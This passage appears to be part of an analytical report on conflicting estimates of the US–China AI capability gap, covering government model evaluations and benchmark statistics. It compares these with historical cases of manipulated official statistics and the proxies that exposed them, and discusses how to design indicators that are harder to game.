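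The next table shows the effect using simple averages of the percentages. CAISI's calculation uses odds, so these averages indicate the direction of the effect but not its exact size.

| Method of averaging | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each domain | 83% | 71% | 63% |
| Equal weight for each benchmark | 87% | 77% | 72% |
| Equal weight for each benchmark, without the three tests | 92% | 87% | 88% |

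On the other six benchmarks alone, V4 appears to have caught up with Opus 4.6, much as it did in DeepSeek's data. But four of those six, GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics tests, could hardly have revealed a large gap, because all three models scored at least 90 percent on them. The tests that produced the eight-month lag left the models the most room to differ, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

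Test conditions also explain part of the disagreement. DeepSeek and CAISI both reported results on SWE-Bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software. DeepSeek listed 80.6 percent for V4 and 80.8 percent for Opus 4.6, while CAISI measured 74 and 79 percent. CAISI said its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in instructions, surrounding software and limits on text. Those differences seem to have lowered V4's score more than Opus's, though one benchmark is too little to establish a pattern.

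### Criticisms of the evaluation

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps its tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. It has promised a fuller description later, but for now readers have to trust that the tasks are fair. Excluding PortBench reduces V4's deficit to Opus 4.6 in the domain-weighted average only from 7.7 points to 6.6. V4 also did about as badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from an independent foundation, as it did on PortBench.

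The equal domain weights are harder to defend, because no fact makes abstract puzzles worth exactly as much as software engineering. A government worried about cyberattacks might give hacking half the weight, and a ministry buying office software might give it none. Because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, it could not choose them to suit the results, but it could still have chosen a set that evaluators expected to favour American models. CAISI had already tested an earlier Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it weaker than even older American models at hacking and software engineering.

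One chart in the V4 evaluation does select benchmarks by result. It shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported next to a second group, which the caption describes as the ones in CAISI's set where V4 lags. This selection does not affect the eight-month estimate, which uses all nine benchmarks, but it makes the contrast with DeepSeek's figures look sharper than it does in the full table.

Brand and Lambert objected to the test conditions too. CAISI gave every model the same simple software and the same limits on text. Developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools, so a simple set-up may understate what all of them can do. Using the same conditions does prevent an evaluator from giving one model extra help. Comparing each model at its best would require different software and instructions for each, and critics could then accuse the evaluator of trying harder with some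 than with others. Brand thinks the gap between open-weight and closed models is smaller than Lambert does.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. When CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", according to a CAISI announcement.

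Some of the V4 findings, however, made Chinese AI harder to dismiss. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested. V4 also cost less to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI chose as the closest match in ability and price. On hacking, UK AISI found that V4 Pro lagged by five to more than seven months, which is a partial check from another government. The check is not fully independent because Britain is an American ally, but anyone with enough chips can download the model and repeat the public tests.

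The Decoder's other criticism was that CAISI showed the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed it holding fairly steady. Brand and Lambert found that the gap had also stayed between three and seven months since R1 in Epoch AI's index, which uses a method much like CAISI's on different benchmarks. Epoch put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to 14. An eight-month lag is a little longer than that average but well within the range.

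The two trends can also be compatible, because CAISI's chart shows the gap in points, which can widen while the lag in months stays the same. If American models gain 250 points in one eight-month period and 460 in the next, a rival that is always eight months behind will trail by 250 points at the end of the first period and 460 at the end of the second.

When V4 came out, McGuire wrote for CFR that a seven-month American lead was due partly to restrictions on Chinese access to computing power, and predicted that closing loopholes would extend the lead to years. A stable lag of seven or eight months is consistent with his explanation, but it could also result from American laboratories having more money or talent.

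### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American evaluators' preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026, covered only hacking. Its main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent and that the leading American models, which the evaluators did not name, averaged 76.2 percent.

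| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker wants, out of 41 | 0 | 20 | – |
| Average step reached in a 32-step simulated network attack | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

K3 was clearly behind the American models and ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. It completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. NIST concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

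The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do. The public versions have safeguards and may refuse to attempt attacks, whereas K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting them. The test is therefore a fair comparison of capability but a poor guide to how useful each model would be to a criminal, who might get more from K3 even though it is weaker.

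NIST acknowledged that its evidence was narrow. It placed K3 on the chart of overall hacking ability using ExploitBench alone, while it placed the other models using more tasks that tested more kinds of skill. The evaluators said K3's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run. None of this concerned office work, mathematics or ordinary programming, and K3 had come second in Artificial Analysis' private test of office work.

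Officials nevertheless used the result as evidence about the overall US–China gap. Lutnick cited the assessment to support the American position, and Sacks backed him, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Sacks wrote on X that the panic over Kimi had to stop because American models were still ahead, and that the gap would be even larger if it included models still inside the laboratories. He also credited Trump's light regulation and warned against unnecessary rules. The test supported the claim of an American lead only in hacking. It included no unreleased model that outsiders could identify, and it did not measure the effects of regulation.

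The reassurance was also short-lived. In UK AISI's December test, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, which had been at the frontier in June.

### Bloomberg's percentages and Chinese state media

On the day the K3 assessment came out, a much smaller estimate of the gap was also in the news. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous twelve months. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 58 percent below the American average. The two figures are compatible because the 6 percent estimate predated K3 and concerned general performance, but a speaker could choose which one to cite.

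By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was about 3 percent. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) led with that number and called it the lowest on record. The state newspaper also cited Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who said China was two to three months behind, and a Stanford University finding that the best American model had led by only 2.7 percent in March. It did not mention CAISI's eight-month estimate or the K3 assessment.

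Alongside its boasts, the article quoted a former head of a Chinese government research institute on weaknesses in demanding reasoning and tool use, and a Tsinghua professor on the need to catch up in chips. But two of its figures are hard to reconcile. Stanford put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May. The October figure is a record only within Bloomberg's series, and a reader who combined the two series would conclude that the gap had tripled in spring and then shrunk again.

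Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also included a warning that the newspaper left out. Just before saying that the distance between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely", the report warned of growing questions about the reliability of benchmarks.

The gap CAISI measured between V4 and GPT-5.5 depends heavily on which benchmarks the average includes. V4 scored 24 percent lower than GPT-5.5 in the domain-weighted average of all nine benchmarks, but 4 percent lower in the average of the six left after excluding hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

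### Why months, percentages and points disagree

Percentage gaps tend to shrink as scores approach 100, even if the weaker model is not catching up in any other sense. The invented scores in the example below produce gaps of 15 and 3 percent, the same as the highest and lowest of Bloomberg Intelligence's figures for 2026.

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Best American score | 60% | 95% |
| Best Chinese score | 51% | 92% |
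| Chinese score is lower by | 15% | 3% |
| Chinese model makes more errors by | 23% | 60% |
| Gap on a scale where 400 points means ten times the odds | 63 points | 87 points |
| Time since an American model first had the Chinese score | 4 months | 6 months |

Using the same four scores and their dates, one newspaper could report that China had nearly closed the gap and another that the gap had grown by half. The October percentage is small mainly because the test has become too easy to show much difference between the models. The errors may matter most to someone who needs reliable work, while the lag in months matters most to someone estimating how long defenders have before a rival reaches today's frontier.

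Percentages are even worse when the scale has no true zero. If two models have ratings of 1,500 and 1,460, the second is 2.7 percent lower. Adding 1,000 to every rating would reduce that gap to 1.6 percent without changing either model's chance of beating the other.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, made the deeper objection that AI capability has no natural scale. A one-degree rise on a thermometer is the same amount of warming wherever it starts, whereas benchmark scores can put models in roughly the right order but do not establish the distances between them. If one person gets six out of ten mathematics questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to call that person 50 percent better.

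This problem also applies to CAISI's scale, even though odds are a real quantity. Lewis accepts that such scales can measure how likely one competitor is to beat another, but he objects to treating that as capability in general. The best chess programs never lose to people, yet chess players might hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess. Similarly, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4's odds of solving a task like those in CAISI's set, but that does not make it 12 times as capable.

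The estimated distance between models also depends on the shape of the curve σ. Lewis argues that other shapes can fit benchmark results equally well but give different distances. CAISI also assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply, while Epoch estimates this sharpness separately for each benchmark. CAISI chose the simpler version partly because it predicted results well. That is a reasonable ground for using it, but it does not show that its units correspond to equal steps in ability.

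Lewis considered the choice of curve a fairly minor problem and worried more that people design benchmarks around current models. SemiAnalysis reported that the gap between open and closed models was 35.8 points at the start of one period and 12.1 at the start of the next. By then, testers had replaced school arithmetic with much harder questions, and DeepSeek had released R1. Because both the tests and the models had changed, comparing the two gaps cannot show how much the open models had gained.

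Part of Lewis's objection does not apply to a lag measured in months, because finding the American model that matches V4 requires only the order of the scores. Stretching or squeezing the scale would leave V4 level with GPT-5. The order still depends on the tests, though. V4 beat Opus 4.6, then two months old, on all three mathematics tests but clearly lost to it on hacking, so its lag varies by skill. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warned that a single "distance" hides such differences.

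Estimated lags can also change abruptly when the leader improves in steps. Epoch AI gave Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, a score of 149.9, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, a score of 151.6. The first American model to reach GLM-5.1's level was GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, so the lag was eight months. Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5, and the first American model to score higher than Kimi K2.6 was Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the lag was five months. A difference of 1.7 points, much smaller than the margin of error on either score, shortened China's apparent lag by three months in less than two weeks.

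## Manipulated official statistics and the proxies that exposed them

Governments argued about each other's economic and military figures long before they argued about AI models. In several of those disputes, investigators eventually found out who had changed which number, which rarely happens with AI indicators. Some also involved an independent proxy, a quantity that moves with the true figure and that the people reporting the figure don't control. For example, a province's electricity use may be a proxy for its economic output.

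### Chinese provincial output

China's Communist Party promoted local officials partly on economic results that the officials reported themselves. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, a northeastern province, told the provincial legislature that its cities and counties had reported false data from 2011 to 2014. He said the officials responsible had wanted to advance their careers (Fortune, 2017).

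When Liaoning's government admitted to falsifying data, the governor, Chen Qiufa, spoke mainly about fiscal revenue, although the headline of Caixin Global's *Liaoning Government Admits False Growth Data from 2011-14* (2017) suggests that the province had faked its growth rate. Officials had exaggerated revenue by about 20 percent overall and doubled it in some counties, according to Caixin Global's *Finance Ministry Calls Liaoning Data Inflation ‘Severe Breach of National Law’* (2017). The false figures hurt residents. According to an audit document quoted in Wu's *Liaoning admits to falsifying data* (2017), the figures affected transfers from the central government, presumably because a county that looks rich receives less help.

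Auditors and inspectors uncovered the fraud. Shine's *Liaoning lies expose woes of collecting financial data* notes that a central inspection group had warned the province about false economic data in 2014. Chen took office only in 2015, so he was admitting to fraud under his predecessors, and lower past figures would make the slump during his own term look milder. The admission was therefore not much against his interest. It is believable mainly because he was citing the National Audit Office, as Tang reported in *Chinese province admits to cooking its books*.

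A year later, Inner Mongolia made a clearer admission about output when it said that about 40 percent of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Outsiders already had reason for suspicion, because the provinces' combined output should equal the national total but exceeded it by about 11 percent in 2012. Part of that excess, however, came from different provinces honestly counting the same company's production. According to Asia Times (2017), the Financial Times also found provinces that depended more on commodities than Liaoning did but had reported no similar contraction.

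The central government responded by moving the calculation from the provinces to the National Bureau of Statistics. Asia Times reported a plan to make the change by 2020, and the bureau took over starting with the 2019 figures.

Li Keqiang, who later became China's premier, was sceptical of such figures when he was Liaoning's party secretary. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, described in an article reposted by volewica (2023), he smiled as he called figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, "for reference only". He reportedly preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank lending. Economists later combined the three into a "Li Keqiang index", commonly weighted at 40, 25 and 35 percent respectively.

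In 2015 electricity use rose by 0.5 percent, rail freight fell by 11.9 percent and lending rose by about 14 percent. With those weights the index grew by about 2 percent, while the government reported growth of 6.9 percent. The gap suggested a hidden slump, but some of it arose because the index was suited to heavy industry and the economy was moving away from it. Services had grown to about half of the economy, and a software firm needs much less electricity and rail freight than a steelworks.

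### Greek deficits

Countries that wanted to adopt the euro had to keep their budget deficits to about 3 percent of GDP. Greece reported a deficit of 1.8 percent for 1999 and joined in 2001. After a review in 2004, it revised the 1999 figure to 3.4 percent. Greek officials had left out some military spending and overstated the surpluses of social security funds, among other things.

A larger revision came in October 2009, when a newly elected Greek government raised the expected deficit for that year from 3.7 percent of GDP to 12.5 percent. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, later put it above 15 percent, which shows that the new government had not exaggerated the deficit to make its predecessor look bad.

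Outsiders could have checked a reported deficit against the national debt, since

increase in debt = deficit + other adjustments.

If a government reports a deficit of €2 billion and its debt rises by €6 billion, it has to explain the other €4 billion. It may have borrowed to buy shares in a company, which adds to the debt but not the deficit. But if large gaps like this recur every year, the government may be hiding spending in them. Von Hagen and Wolff found in *What Do Deficits Tell Us About Debt?* (2006) that the EU's budget rules had led governments to do this. Debt is harder to hide than a deficit because lenders keep their own records of what they are owed.

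Another check uses the first digits of the published numbers. In many large collections of financial figures, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which is about 30 percent for 1 and under 5 percent for 9. People who invent numbers tend to use the digits more evenly. In *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011), Rauch and colleagues found that Greece's data departed from this pattern more than those of any other euro member. But they published after the crisis had begun, when everyone knew where to look, and an unusual pattern of digits can also have innocent causes.

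The revisions helped destroy lenders' confidence, and in May 2010 Greece needed €110 billion in emergency loans. The EU gave Eurostat more power to audit national accounts, and Greece set up an independent statistical authority. Greek prosecutors then pursued its first head, Andreas Georgiou, for allegedly inflating the deficit, although Eurostat had accepted his figures. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* cites Greece and Argentina as examples of manipulation in relatively democratic countries, so elections alone do not prevent it.

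### Why rankings influence governments

Deficits and output figures matter partly because laws and promotions depend on them, but a ranking can influence a government even when nothing official depends on it. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examines the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, which compared business regulation in about 190 economies. The Bank had no explicit authority over that regulation.

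In their account, a ranking influences governments through the people who see it. It reduces a complicated set of laws to one comparison, which journalists can report and investors can use as a rule of thumb. Voters and local businesses learn that other countries have less red tape. Ministers expect these groups to react and change the rules to avoid embarrassment. Civil servants also want to protect their own reputations, and a leader may welcome a poor ranking as an argument against domestic opponents of reform. A 2005 World Bank staff report compared the effect to sport, where "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". In 2006, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced that he wanted his country to be among the top ten by 2010.

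The effect of a ranking is hard to separate from the effect of the conditions it describes, since investors would prefer a well-regulated country even if nobody ranked it. Doshi and colleagues therefore varied the information given to professional investors in an experiment, and found that the rankings themselves changed how the investors judged opportunities. Similarly, Kelley and Simmons found in *Politics by Number* that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking when they appeared in the US government's annual report on the subject.

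AI leaderboards could well influence ministries in this way, because they offer the same kind of simple comparison to the same kinds of people. The Doing Business evidence makes that more plausible, but that ranking had the World Bank's reputation behind it, and governments could see from it which laws to change.

### The Doing Business ranking

Governments had a reason to complain about the ranking because it was influential. China placed 78th in the 2017 edition, and its officials repeatedly told the World Bank's leaders that this did not reflect its reforms. The Bank was then negotiating with its member governments for more capital and wanted China's support. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers the Bank hired, reconstructs what happened next from a review of 80,000 documents and interviews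 with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In October 2017 the finished draft of the 2018 edition put China in 85th place. Its score had improved, but nearby countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected it for political reasons. Staff then considered using only the better of the results for Beijing and Shanghai, but that method would have raised other countries too.

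In the end a few managers looked for judgements they could plausibly reverse with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. For example, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had one like it. Three such changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th. As can happen on a crowded AI leaderboard, a small change in score produced a politically useful change in rank.

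For the 2020 edition, Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of the list of most improved countries. An employee checked Jordan's data and found them correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. One change was to the time needed to comply with a tax, and the team had to make the same change for the United Arab Emirates because its tax was similar.

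Djankov also had the team ignore three of Azerbaijan's reforms. He suspected its government of influencing the businesspeople who supplied the data, but the team's check confirmed most of the reforms. He also brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said this broke the Bank's practice, but none could produce a written rule against it.

Employees, not an outside proxy, exposed the changes when they reported them in June 2020, after Djankov had left. Many had feared for their jobs, and some on short contracts had feared losing the right to live in the United States. The economist Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, had worried earlier about how easily people could manipulate the rankings. He wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had been right to worry.

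The Bank paused the report in August 2020 and published corrections that December. According to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*, China should have fallen to 85th, Saudi Arabia should not have led the list of most improved countries, and Azerbaijan should have been among the top ten improvers. The Emirates' rank did not change. The Bank ended the report on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

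Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* quotes a statement from Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of inappropriate conduct. The Bank's own staff altered the numbers. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including on how to improve their Doing Business results, so it had a financial interest in showing that the advice worked. An organisation that does business with the governments it ranks may not be an independent source, even if it has no country of its own to favour.

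### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. This fear was useful to the American air force, which wanted money for new aircraft, and to the Soviet air force, which wanted to look strong. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have several hundred bombers within a few years, and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget.

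That summer the United States began sending U-2 spy planes over Soviet territory. Pedlow and Welzenbach report in a declassified history for the Central Intelligence Agency that photographs of nine bomber bases showed none of the new Bison bombers that had caused the alarm, and that the estimates came down.

The missile gap took longer to disprove. After Khrushchev's boasts about Soviet missile production, American analysts thought the Soviet Union might have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The U-2 photographs did not show them, but the planes had covered only part of an enormous country. Suppose there are ten missile sites in random places and the planes have photographed 15 percent of the territory. The chance that they have missed every site is

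(1 − 0.15)^10 = 0.20.

Someone who believes the missiles exist can reasonably keep believing it. If the photographs cover 60 percent of the territory, the chance that they miss all ten sites falls to about one in 10,000.

In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 American intelligence had reduced its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

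In the meantime, John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president on the missile gap. President Eisenhower had photographs that cast doubt on it but could not publish them without revealing how the United States had obtained them, so the wrong figure continued to influence voters. In October 1961 Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead, but by then it had committed itself to a much larger missile force. Some historians think the humiliation of this announcement helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba a year later, so correcting a false indicator can carry risks too.

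### Measuring exaggerated growth from space

Researchers can also use satellites to check economic figures, because towns and roads usually become brighter at night as an economy grows. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared reported GDP with satellite records of night-time light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth.

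He did not assume that light measures output perfectly. He asked whether the same increase in light came with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. In simplified form, his regression is

ln(GDP) = country effect + year effect + β ln(light) + γA + δ(A × ln(light)) + error.

The variable A measures how autocratic a country is, scaled here from 0 (freest) to 1 (least free). The country effect removes permanent differences between countries, such as size, and the year effect removes changes common to all countries. A 1 percent increase in light comes with an increase in reported GDP of β (beta) percent in the freest countries and β + δ (delta) percent in the least free.

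Suppose that true growth is β times the growth in light everywhere, and that the least free countries multiply their true growth by 1 + s when they report it. Their reported growth is then β(1 + s) times the growth in light, so

β + δ = β(1 + s), which gives s = δ / β.

If β were 0.30 and δ were 0.105, s would be 0.35, the exaggeration Martinez estimated for autocracies. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of true growth of 2 percent reported as 2.7 percent.

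The method is weakest in assuming that light and true growth have the same relationship under every kind of government. If autocracies more often grow by building factories that add much output and little light, δ would be positive even if no government lied. Roger (2018), in *Blinded by the Light?*, found that this relationship varies substantially between countries, which undermines using a single slope for all of them.

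The older satellites had faults too. According to *Lost in Translation?* (2025), they produced blurred images, could not distinguish bright city centres from dimmer suburbs, and passed over earlier in the evening as they aged. The review also notes that their data predict economic activity better for whole countries than for small areas, so Martinez's country-level use of them is among the safer ones.

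An earlier draft, Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?*, sets out many of the tests.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do differences in industry, urbanisation or access to electricity explain the gap? | No |
| Do poverty or weak statistical offices explain it? | No |
| Is it larger when good news is more valuable? | Yes, in years of low growth and before elections |
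| Does it depend on foreign aid? | Yes; in poor countries that began with access to cheap loans and grants, it appeared only after they became too rich to qualify |
| Is it the same for every part of GDP? | No; it appears in investment and government spending but not in private consumption, exports or imports |
| Does it appear in countries that follow the International Monetary Fund's stricter data standard? | No |

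The results on aid and on the parts of GDP are the most persuasive. A government that needs aid has a reason to look poor until it no longer qualifies, but the structure of its economy is unlikely to change much at that moment. Outsiders can check exports and imports against trading partners' records, but they have much less to check government spending against. Deliberate exaggeration explains the pattern much better than a general fault in the satellite data does.

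The 35 percent figure is an average and cannot be used to correct a single country's growth. In 2026, Swedish foreign minister Malmer Stenergard wrote in *Opinion piece on Russia in The New York Times* that Russia had reported growth of about 13 percent between 2020 and 2024, while night lights implied a contraction of about 8 percent. If Russia had exaggerated at Martinez's average rate, its true growth would have been nearly 10 percent. War may make a government lie more, but it may also make light a worse proxy, since a city that dims its streets because of drone attacks looks poorer from space. Sweden also had an interest in the result, as the minister was arguing that sanctions worked and that Europe should add to them. She acknowledged that not everyone agreed with Sweden's assessment.

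### Are China's national figures wrong?

Martinez found that China had one of the largest gaps between reported economic growth and growth in night-time light. By the measure of long-run growth in his 2018 draft, the reported data put China's economy in 2008 at more than 3.3 times its 1992 size. His correction lowered this to a little under 2.5 times, though the draft used a lower estimate of the exaggeration than the published paper.

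Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin also used night lights but reached almost the opposite conclusion in *China's GDP Growth May Be Understated* (2017). They started with the kind of indicators Li had preferred and used light as an independent benchmark to calculate which weights best predicted growth, rather than choosing the weights themselves. They found no sign of the collapse that many people had suspected in late 2015, and their results were consistent with growth above the official rate.

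The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Martinez's correction covers sixteen years, while the 2015 dispute was about a sudden slump, and a government can exaggerate growth for years without hiding a crash. Clark and colleagues also relied on indicators that Chinese institutions report, so any exaggeration in those indicators would carry over into their estimate. Their study is stronger evidence against a concealed collapse than for the accuracy of the official growth rate.

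Provincial fraud does not necessarily make the national total wrong either, because national statisticians know about it and reduce the provincial figures. In *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), Chen, Chen, Hsieh and Song checked those reductions partly against value-added tax records, in which companies are tempted to understate their sales because higher sales mean more tax. Chen et al. found that the reductions were about right until 2007 or 2008 and too small afterwards. They estimated that annual growth between 2010 and 2016 was 1.8 percentage points below the official rate.

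### What makes a proxy informative

Simple algebra shows when a proxy can reveal manipulation. Let g be true growth and m the exaggeration, so that reported growth is

r = g + m.

The proxy, such as the growth in electricity use, is

p = λg + n + a.

Here λ (lambda) is how much the proxy moves with each point of true growth, n is random noise, and a is any change that the reporter makes to the proxy. An analyst estimates true growth as p / λ and compares it with the report:

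r − p/λ = m − (n + a)/λ.

The difference equals the exaggeration only if the noise is small, the analyst has the right value of λ, and a is zero. For example, if reported growth is 7 percent, electricity growth is 4 percent and λ is 0.8, the analyst estimates true growth at 5 percent and the exaggeration at 2 percentage points.

The proxy must have a stable relationship with true growth. If the economy has shifted towards services and λ has fallen to 0.6, true growth is 6.7 percent and there is almost no exaggeration. People who used the Li Keqiang index in 2015 may have overlooked such a shift. If noise in the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the estimate of true growth has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a difference of 2 points could easily be chance. Averaging over four years with independent noise halves the estimate's standard deviation to 0.75 points, so a steady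 difference of 2 points would be much harder to dismiss.

The proxy must also be outside the reporter's control. If local officials can raise the electricity figure by 1.6 percentage points to 5.6 percent, the analyst will estimate true growth at 7 percent and miss the exaggeration. Soviet leaders could mislead observers with an air show but could not hide the absence of bombers at nine airfields.

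Finally, the reporter's rewards and punishments should not depend on the proxy. An official who could falsify electricity data has no reason to do so while everyone looks at GDP, but gains one when superiors and investors start looking at electricity, as the formal model of gaming describes.

The cable with Li's remark leaked in 2010, and his indicators became popular among economists. In June 2012, the New York Times article *Chinese Data Mask Depth of Slowdown, Executives Say* reported that local and provincial Chinese officials had pressed power plant managers not to report the full fall in electricity demand. Its sources, executives in the industry, could not show that the indicators' popularity was the reason, and the officials may mainly have wanted to hide the slowdown from Beijing. Either way, the electricity figures had become less trustworthy just when people were relying on them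 more. The article also pointed to record piles of unburned coal at the country's biggest storage sites, a proxy that was harder to hide.

Governments could also start to manipulate night light. It was a good check on reported growth between 1992 and 2013 partly because few governments cared how bright their countries looked from space. Lighting up a whole country for show would be expensive, but a government that knows its rivals are using night light to argue for sanctions has at least some reason to try it in the places that matter most.

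### Physical proxies for AI

AI development also leaves physical traces, and analysts can use them to check what developers and governments report.

| Proxy | What it can limit | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | The number of chips running at a site | The site may serve customers instead of training models, and the owner may report the figure |
| Satellite images of data centres | The size of a site and its cooling equipment | Buildings may stand empty, and roofs hide which chips are inside |
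| Chip shipments | The stock of chips in a country | Smuggling and the rental of chips abroad do not appear, and sellers have their own interests |

These proxies set limits on how much computing a developer could have done. For a training run at one site,

operations = power × time × operations per unit of energy.

A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, with chips and cooling that together achieve 3 × 10^11 useful operations per joule, can perform about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. If a developer claims to have performed ten times as many there, either the claim is false or the chips are much more efficient than the analyst assumed. The proxies are much less useful for checking a claim to have used very little compute, as DeepSeek made about V3, because a large site can be used for many other things.

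They also measure inputs, while the government tests of AI models measure outputs. Inputs predict outputs less well as algorithms improve, as Anthropic's models showed in 2026. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, work that needed the 100-megawatt site would need only about 11 megawatts two years later. In the algebra above, λ keeps changing, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast. This distorts comparisons between countries less if both have the same methods, but laboratories keep some methods secret.

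## Designing indicators that are harder to game

Physical evidence such as electricity use can put an upper limit on how much computing a developer could have done, but only a test shows what the finished model can do. Evaluators can make tests harder to game in several ways, but each has drawbacks, and a determined developer or government could probably get around any one of them.

### Fixing tests and conditions in advance

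An evaluator that names its tests before it sees any results cannot later drop those on which its own country's models did badly. CAISI named its tests in advance when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. But the evaluator must then keep a test that turns out to be faulty or too easy, and it can still choose tests it expects a rival to fail. Drawing the tests at random would reduce that freedom. If two governments agreed on 30 suitable benchmarks and drew nine after the developers had finished their models, neither could tailor the selection, although an unlucky draw might favour one side.

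Equal testing conditions prevent an evaluator from giving one model more help than another. In the V4 evaluation, CAISI allowed each model 1 million "weighted tokens" of text on its hacking test and PortBench, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified.

But testers can define equal conditions in different ways. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, published on 27 October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort, at $0.98 a task, and 58 at maximum effort, at $10.04 a task. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Claude, the American model, was therefore 11 points behind or 12 points ahead, depending on how much computing the tester allowed it.

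Developers can also adapt to whichever limit the evaluator sets for every model. A developer can train its model to finish just inside a limit on text length, or cut its prices during the test if the limit is on spending. Publishing each model's score at several levels of cost leaves less room for this, but requires the evaluator to run every test several times.

### Replacing worn-out tasks

AI models eventually solve most of a public test, or developers train them on it. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the best scores rose from 44 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that has not trained on the test cannot score much above 93 percent. AI companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

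New tasks make earlier leaks useless and allow strong models to score differently from one another, but good tasks are hard to write. Lambert (2026) argued in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than evaluators have of how to create meaningful tests.

Replacing tasks also makes scores hard to compare over time, so officials can't easily follow the trend. Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July, but the model's score of 44 in October came from a different version of the index. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) still gave the older figure on 16 September.

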